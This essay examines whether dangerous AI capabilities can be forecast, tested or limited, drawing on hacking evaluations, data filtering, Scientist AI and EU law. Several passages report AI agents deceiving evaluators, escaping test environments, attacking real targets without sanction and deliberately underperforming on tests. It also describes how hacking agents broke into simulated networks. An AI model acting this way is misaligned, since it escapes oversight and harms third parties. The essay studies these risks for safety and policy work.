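Loss may allow broader predictions about a model's abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, including ones that are hard to know in advance. If so, a developer who copies a well-studied model's data and stops training at the same loss can expect few surprises, even from abilities that nobody has listed. The match is not exact, however, because Xu and colleagues found that smaller models could outscore larger ones at the same loss, and that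 changing how the learning rate fell during training affected mathematics scores. Developers also can't use this comparison to rule out surprises in a model with a lower loss than any before it, which is what leading developers usually want to build.

Developers can also try to predict new abilities from the ones they are training. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws grew out of its training in coding, so someone could have guessed at it beforehand, written a test and tried to forecast the score. Before each training run, developers could ask which harmful tasks use the same skills as the useful ones.

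Developers can list abilities that a model might gain and test for them, but this works only for dangers that someone thinks of. Making a long list costs little compared with training a leading model, and a wrong guess only wastes a test. An ability with no obvious connection to the training would still be missing from the list, and developers could discover it only after the model existed.

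## Can testing reveal everything a system can do?

Once a model exists, developers can look for its abilities directly by giving it tasks. A capability evaluation usually has four steps:

1. The evaluators choose tasks that represent an ability, such as breaking into a company's network.
2. They try to get the model to perform at its best, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. AI researchers call this elicitation.
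3. They score each attempt.
4. They infer from the scores what the model could do on tasks they didn't give it.

Success on a test is usually conclusive evidence that a system has the ability being tested. If a model breaks into a network without help, it can break into that network. The main exceptions are tests that a model can pass without the ability. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that models can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts.

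A failure is harder to interpret because it may reflect limits that the evaluators set. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of hacking skills, allows an agent 150 steps to break into a website, 500 steps to move through a company's internal network, and two hours for either. An agent that needed 501 steps for the network task would get the same result as one that could never do it. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested agents on 1,148 simulated networks and counted refusing, stopping early or running out of time as failure. The best model failed on nearly half of the networks, but not all of those were necessarily beyond its ability.

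### What 300 failures establish

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can break into websites. They draw 300 tasks at random from a large collection, and the model fails all of them. A model that could do 1% of the tasks in the collection would fail all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the evaluators can be 95% confident that the model's success rate on the collection is below about 1%. But this conclusion depends on how they ran the test.

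The trials have to be independent. Suppose the evaluators picked only 30 tasks, gave the model each one ten times, and still recorded 300 failures. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the repeats add no information. The evaluators then have only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

As with the scans, the limit applies only to tasks like those in the collection. Another 2,700 failed attacks on websites would lower the limit to about 0.1%, but the evaluators still wouldn't know whether the model can attack the control system of a power station. Nobody has a complete collection of tasks to draw from, and this is the main obstacle to finding everything a general-purpose system can do.

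The limit holds only for the elicitation methods the evaluators used. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of failing all 300 trials. If someone later found a method that raised its success rate 20-fold, it would succeed 10% of the time.

### How much elicitation changes the result

A twentyfold improvement is plausible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a project that improved a model's performance on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times, using techniques such as giving the model tools and having it reason step by step.

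Smaller gains can still change the conclusion about what a system can do. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software faults in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold. The best public scaffold for the same model reached 62.2%. The best scaffolds often include knowledge about the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug and for writing test cases, so some of the gain comes from the people who built them. This hardly matters for safety, since an attacker can build a scaffold too.

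*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, reports a finding by METR that on some agent tasks, elicitation affected results much more than model version did. A poorly elicited new model could therefore look weaker than a well-elicited old one.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that models with bigger budgets solved more challenges in the hacking benchmark Cybench, but on BOTS v1, which tests defensive work, the most expensive runs were not reliably the best. The extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had already missed the crucial data. Evaluators who only increase the budget may therefore conclude that a model has reached its limit when it needed a different approach.

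The Google DeepMind paper recommends that evaluators put about as much effort into eliciting a model's capabilities as a motivated criminal would. Thorough elicitation also helps check that nobody has altered a model so that it fails tests it could pass. But the paper acknowledges that a model's performance can always be improved, so there is no clear point at which to stop. Evaluators usually have a few weeks before a release, while users may keep inventing new methods for years.

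### Using one model to test another

More elicitation doesn't help with kinds of task that nobody thought to test. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) tried to find such tasks using methods from open-ended search. A "scientist" model proposes tasks for a "subject" model, and the same model can play both roles.

The scientist sees a random sample of earlier tasks from an archive and writes a new one as a short program, with instructions and a scoring method. It checks its work for errors and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and keeps it only if it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts the task several times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

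With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, which fell into 25 groups such as code, puzzles and legal interpretation. Each task cost about ten cents. GPT-4o solved a new version of a famous logic riddle with 17 clues, but it failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, and the automatic scoring was somewhat too generous. One success that Lu and colleagues highlight seems to have been scored too generously. The task describes an object that looks like a rectangle with a triangle on top when seen from the side. GPT-4o called it a square pyramid, which would look like a plain triangle.

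The search was far from complete. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. At the 20% rate, another 1,000 rounds would add about 200 tasks.

The choice of scientist also made a big difference. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over that role, it found 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, including kinds that GPT-4o had not proposed, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echoes. GPT-4o was still the subject, so the additional tasks came from the change of scientist. Lu and colleagues also found that repeated runs with the same scientist produced similar collections, which they regard as a stable signature of the subject. But similar collections could also mean that every run missed the same capabilities. The researchers recommend using several scientists and combining the method with existing tests.

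These experiments covered only written tasks with a single reply, so they could not have revealed an ability that takes an agent hours of work. Today's models would probably make better scientists than GPT-4o, but they would still have to think of a task and recognise a good answer, which is hardest for abilities that no earlier model has had.

### A simulated network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for dangerous abilities, and its 2026 hacking tests show how quickly a test can become too easy. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model was the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Performance was still improving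 when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

Mythos Preview failed a second test, "Cooling Tower", which involved attacking an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

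AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research and keeps its research systems separate from its other systems. Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools but no passwords for the company's systems. It had to obtain a scrambled form of an administrator's password that would give it control of the research systems.

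| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These results come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, which puts its success rate there above about 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". In about seven months, the best result went from 3 successes in 10 on a weakly defended network to success every time on a hardened one.

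*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion, and one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. But AISI thought that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

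The change in design matters more for finding unexpected abilities. AISI had planted a weakness in its earlier networks, so a model could succeed by finding a route the designers already knew. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new network had no such route, so the models had to do original research. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. They also exploited a misconfigured router, which let them fake connections from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This gave them a better starting position than AISI intended, but it also shows that a test with a fixed goal and no fixed route can reveal methods its designers had not foreseen.

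It was still a test of hacking, an ability that everyone expected the models to have. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 leading systems in fields that include computer security, chemistry and biology. People chose those fields because they could already imagine the dangers. A test that leaves the route open can reveal a new way of doing something in those fields, but it won't reveal an ability outside them.

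Zero Energy also can't show how much more the two successful models could do, because they solved it every time. GPT-6 Astra did less well in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that includes finding new flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the "Elite" level. It solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so the evaluators' labels were a poor guide to how difficult the challenges would be for the model.

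### Test results and real use

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between a model's performance in pre-release tests and in the real world. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores, however, stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. The benchmarks evidently did not represent the conversations in which the errors occurred.

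Developers also use red teams, groups of people or automated systems that search for ways to misuse a model. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a red team can adapt its attacks to the model and follow up anything suspicious. But its findings depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues stress that finding no risks does not mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

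Some developers have sensibly added safeguards when tests were inconclusive about a danger. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In 2026 OpenAI likewise wrote that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

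### Whether some agents can't be tested safely

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that even with the best evaluators, testing would fail for advanced agents that make long-term plans, including those trained by rewarding success. Such an agent may have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because they could otherwise stop it from reaching its goal.

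Testing a very capable agent by giving it a real opportunity to escape is dangerous. If the opportunity isn't real, the agent may recognise this and behave well until it has a better one, so evaluators learn little from its good behaviour. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

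An incident at AISI in July 2026 illustrates the first half of the dilemma. The institute was testing agents on a security challenge with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. An isolated network would have prevented the harm, but the evaluators would not have seen how the agents treated real targets.

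The same incident counts against the second half, at least for today's agents, because the test did uncover dangerous behaviour. Cohen and colleagues could reply that their argument concerns more capable agents, which would be better at hiding such behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

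A critic could also reply that the dilemma is mainly about what an agent chooses to do. Evaluators can often test what an agent can do by telling it to try, as AISI did with Zero Energy, where the targets were simulated. This works less well if the agent deliberately underperforms, which researchers have observed in experiments. It also fails for some of the worst dangers, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. The most convincing test would be to let a novice try, so evaluators have to rely on safer tasks that represent only part of the work.

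Another possible reply is that a test can be both fairly safe and fairly informative. Evaluators could offer an agent a fake opportunity that is very hard to tell from a real one, or test a series of gradually more capable agents and stop at the first sign of trouble. But the fake has to become more convincing as agents improve, and evaluators can stop in time only if the trouble appears gradually. They could also examine an agent's internal workings for signs of deception, but Bengio and colleagues consider current methods for this unreliable.

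These replies make a good case for continuing to test, but they don't give a regulator a way to show that a very capable agent is safe. The proposed ban would also require regulators to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable" before there is anything to test. They would have to rely on forecasts or on the resources that a developer plans to use.

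## Can a system's range be limited by design or by law?

If no test can find every dangerous ability, a developer might try to stop some abilities from arising, for example by leaving a subject out of a model's training data. A developer could also let an AI know almost anything but restrict what it does with that knowledge. Governments can set limits too, but lawmakers regulating a general-purpose system have to describe something whose uses nobody has fixed.

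### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A model can't state a fact that it was never given and can't work out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their main concern was open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can't take these models back or monitor how people use them.

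They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered data and others on filtered versions. The full filter had two stages:

1. Software searched every document for terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. More than 90% of the training documents passed this check and stayed in.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, read the rest and removed those it judged dangerous.

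The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of those in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier, it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers measured what the models had learned with a public test of fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model couldn't compare the choices, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had no noticeable effect on the models' performance in unrelated subjects.

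O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, whereas people could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred. This is encouraging, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could easily train for longer. Good training text may be harder to get than computing time. The project that produced the test and its documents reportedly cost more than $200,000, and material about real weapons would probably be harder to assemble.

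Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself, although a person who can search for them needs the model less. Circuit breaking, which scrambles how a model processes harmful text, helped against supplied passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

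Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Someone also has to choose what to filter out, so the method offers little protection against dangers nobody has thought of.

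### Hacking skill that survives the filter

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a similar experiment on a far larger model. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training continued (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

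Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
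|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. An attacker could make up the difference with more attempts. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, the released model's success rate would exceed 90.5% by the fifth attempt. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it might need more. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched Anthropic's best model of June 2026 on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the institute's hardest one.

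Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own account, K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

There are two plausible reasons why the filter achieved so much less here than in the biology experiments. One is that Moonshot started from K3 and so could not remove what K3 had already learned. The other is that hacking depends less on facts. A model can't deduce which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment, but it can find a flaw in a program by reading the source code and working out what happens in unusual conditions, as programmers do when they fix bugs. Claude Mythos Preview became good at finding flaws without training on security tasks, which supports the second reason.

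Moonshot's comparison can't separate the two reasons. To do that, someone would have to filter out security material from the start of training a model of this size. But if the second reason is mostly right, a developer who wants a model to be bad at hacking may have to make it worse at programming, and few would do that. Moonshot didn't do it with its released model, which scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

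The same problem could eventually arise in biology. A 6.9-billion-parameter model that has never read about a laboratory technique is unlikely to reinvent it, but a much more capable model might use the general biology left in its training data to work out some of what the filter removed. Experiments on small models can't rule this out.

### Erasing an ability after training

Training a leading model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove abilities from finished models. Researchers call this unlearning, and by 2025 the results were poor. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering at first, but it quickly lost its effect once the model was trained further, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents might accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge.

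One explanation is that unlearning mostly hides an ability but leaves the knowledge in the weights, so a little more training brings the ability back. Lee and colleagues (2025) had more success by training a new model on filtered data and the outputs of an older one, so that the new model never acquired the ability. They tested this only on models with up to 500 million parameters and against retraining attacks of up to 500 steps. Unlearning is more useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where users can't retrain it.

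### Many bounded services

Other researchers accept that AI will have a very wide range but try to avoid putting all of it into one agent with a long-term goal. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services". LessWrong defines a service as something that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A translation service, for example, takes a document, returns it in another language and stops. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything an AGI could. In Drexler's model, agents are one class of product "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*).

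Critics object that somebody will combine the separate services. A program that finds software flaws, one that writes persuasive emails and one that moves money might each be acceptable alone, but a short loop of code that calls all three could carry out a fraud. Testing each service separately would not reveal this, and 100 services can be called in a million different sequences of three. A person who wants to get rich would also rather have an agent that earns money unsupervised than a catalogue of tools. Bayesian Investor (2022) found fairly convincing Drexler's view that useful tools will arrive well before AGI with broad goals, but also sympathised with those who expect developers to want agents at about the same time.

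Defenders reply that combining services is a choice, and that at each connection people can inspect what passes between the services, set a budget or require approval. A company also has little need for an agent with open-ended goals when it can order a series of limited jobs.

Developers have not kept the parts separate. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training one model jointly across "hundreds of downstream domains", and other leading models are similarly broad. Someone could still use such a model for one bounded job at a time, which keeps part of Drexler's idea. But a bounded job can still be dangerous, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's hardest simulated network. Limits on time and resources make it harder for an AI to pursue its own plan over months, but they do little to prevent people from using it for harmful jobs.

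### A system that predicts but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that people could lose control of an AI only if it had intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world, so removing any one of these would prevent most losses of control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could affect the world only by answering questions with probabilities.

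It would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer Y is, given a question X:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, θ) · P(θ | data)

The sum runs over the theories θ. A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data and the shorter it is. Each extra 10 bits of length divides its initial weight by 1,024, so writing a hidden agenda into a theory lowers that weight. The system would also treat most text only as evidence that someone wrote it, and estimate separately whether it was true. Today's models learn by imitating text, and Bengio and colleagues worry that the models pick up human goals and dishonesty from it.

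Such a system could also check the actions of an ordinary agent. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, and a proposed action has a 20% chance of causing serious harm under the first and none under the second. The average risk is 10%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action. A system that had settled on the second theory would allow it.

A user could put goals back into the system with a simple program that asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve some aim, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility, and point out that someone could also ask for the design of a biological weapon with no agent involved. They propose having another copy of the Scientist AI estimate the harm from each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the risk is too high. This copy would have to be at least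 as capable as the system it guarded. They add that laws and treaties are needed as well as technical measures.

The reply works for a company that wants to be safe and keeps the guardrail on, but not against someone who has stolen the model and switches the guardrail off. The design limits what the AI does by itself but leaves it able to answer the widest possible range of questions, including dangerous ones.

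In the follow-up paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. With a guardrail in place, a predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so nothing pushes the system towards that pattern. For example, if a disaster required 50 independent errors, each with a 10% chance, its probability would be 10^−50. But errors in a neural network often share a cause, and one mistaken belief could produce all 50. The strength of the result therefore depends on whether dangerous predictors are as rare as the paper assumes.

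The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by a lack of data, or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. The paper sets requirements for converting ordinary text into the form the system needs but doesn't give a finished method. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one part of a larger arrangement with independent checks and operational controls. For example, when an agent proposes installing a software patch, the predictor could estimate the consequences before other safeguards allow or block it.

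### How European law describes a general system

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, began as a set of rules about uses of AI. It relies heavily on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Software for ranking job applicants, for example, generally counts as high-risk because of its purpose. The provider must define measures and thresholds that suit this purpose in advance, then test the software against them. This is close to the specification that critics of AGI ask for.

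A model that people can use for almost anything has no intended purpose in this sense, so lawmakers added another category, the "general-purpose AI model". Such a model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. Whatever people use it for, its provider has duties such as giving documentation to companies that build on it.

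An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants can take on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider. This sensibly puts responsibility on the party that chose the use, but the employer may know very little about how the model works. The rule also doesn't address abilities that are dangerous in any setting.

### Computing power as a stand-in for range

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so officials rely partly on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that exceeds this threshold but can only transcribe speech does not qualify. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training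 took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then test the model against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the higher threshold. The models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments took about 2.3 × 10^22, below both thresholds.

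A developer can calculate this measure before training begins, and a regulator doesn't have to list the model's abilities first. More computation also tends to produce a more widely capable model. But the measure can miss differences in what models know. In the biology experiments, the filtered and unfiltered models had the same size and read the same number of tokens, so their training took the same amount of computation, yet the filtered model lacked a body of knowledge that the other had.

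A fixed threshold also goes out of date as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations today would take 5 × 10^24 in four years. The presumption would no longer cover it, though it would be just as capable. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model that falls below it. The Act lists criteria for the Commission to consider, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and how many people use it. These relate to the model's range much more directly than computation does, but officials can assess most of them only once a model exists.

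### Enforcement and the exemption for research

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

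The first major dispute concerns models that are not yet on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). According to the same article, some lawyers argued that the law did not cover such tests because of an exemption for research. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

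The lawyers have a good textual argument, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the Act requires providers of the riskiest models to address risks that may come from "development", and the Commission's guidelines treat the main training run as the start of a model's life. One way to reconcile these passages is to apply the duties to the development of any model that its provider later sells. A model used only for research might then remain exempt, even if it was more capable than any model on sale.

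The research exemption is a serious gap for an AI with unlisted abilities, because people are most likely to first encounter those abilities during development. An agent that escapes from a laboratory can do as much damage as one sold to a customer. Legislators exempted research because rules designed for products could burden university experiments that pose little risk. A narrower exemption that excluded models above a computing threshold would address both concerns.

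### Company lists of dangerous capabilities

Companies have written their own rules, which usually name a few dangerous capabilities and set a threshold for each. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reached the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI would then need sufficient safeguards before releasing the model, and at the "Critical" level it would also need them during development.

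Unlike a general promise to be careful, these lists specify what to test and what should follow from the result. But a danger that isn't listed has no threshold, so the framework might not require anyone to test for it or act on it.

Companies also use judgement to decide what goes on the list. OpenAI's earlier framework included persuasion, but the April 2025 version dropped it, and the company said it would handle that risk through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The same ability to manipulate people could therefore have put a model over a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI, whose framework no longer had one for it.

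OpenAI's 2025 framework had a second list, of risks that needed more research before the company could set thresholds. It included a system's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, and deliberate underperformance on tests. The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that companies signing it must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These companies must also look for other systemic risks, although nobody can guarantee that they will find them all.

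Some safeguards don't require a complete list of a system's abilities, so they help against dangers that nobody predicted. A company can release a model to a few customers first, watch for unexpected uses, protect the weights from theft and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A company that publishes the weights gives up most of these safeguards, so an unlisted ability matters more in an open-weight model like Kimi K3.1 Pro than in a model its developer can switch off.

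### Proposals to prohibit the combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a broader limit in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that systems with only one or two of these can supply most of the benefits. AlphaFold is highly intelligent within a narrow subject. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. The Scientist AI would be general and intelligent but not autonomous.

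The essay recommends stricter rules for each additional property a system has. A system with all three would need advance approval and a safety case, and its developers would face strict liability for harm. Aguirre would also ban any model whose training takes more than 10^27 operations, or that runs at more than 10^20 operations per second, until countries agree to lift the cap. The training limit is 100 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In October 2025 Aguirre's institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

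Unlike a list of dangers, this approach lets a regulator restrict a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system without knowing what it might do, because the system's range is enough to trigger the rule.

The boundary is hard to enforce, however, because autonomy is easy to add. The loop that turns a Scientist AI into an agent would also turn a permitted system that has generality and intelligence into a restricted one. The code for such a loop can be short, and anyone who has the weights can write it. A limit on computing power is easier to enforce, since large training runs need expensive chips in large data centres, but it has the same weaknesses as the EU's thresholds. Aguirre's liability rules would give developers a reason to make their systems hard to convert, but the rules would do little to stop a user whom nobody can identify.

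The proposal has also become more demanding since Aguirre wrote it. Some of today's leading models could already count as high on all three properties, depending on where a regulator drew the lines. Enforcing the rules would then mean restricting products that people already use, and downloaded copies of open-weight models would remain in circulation.
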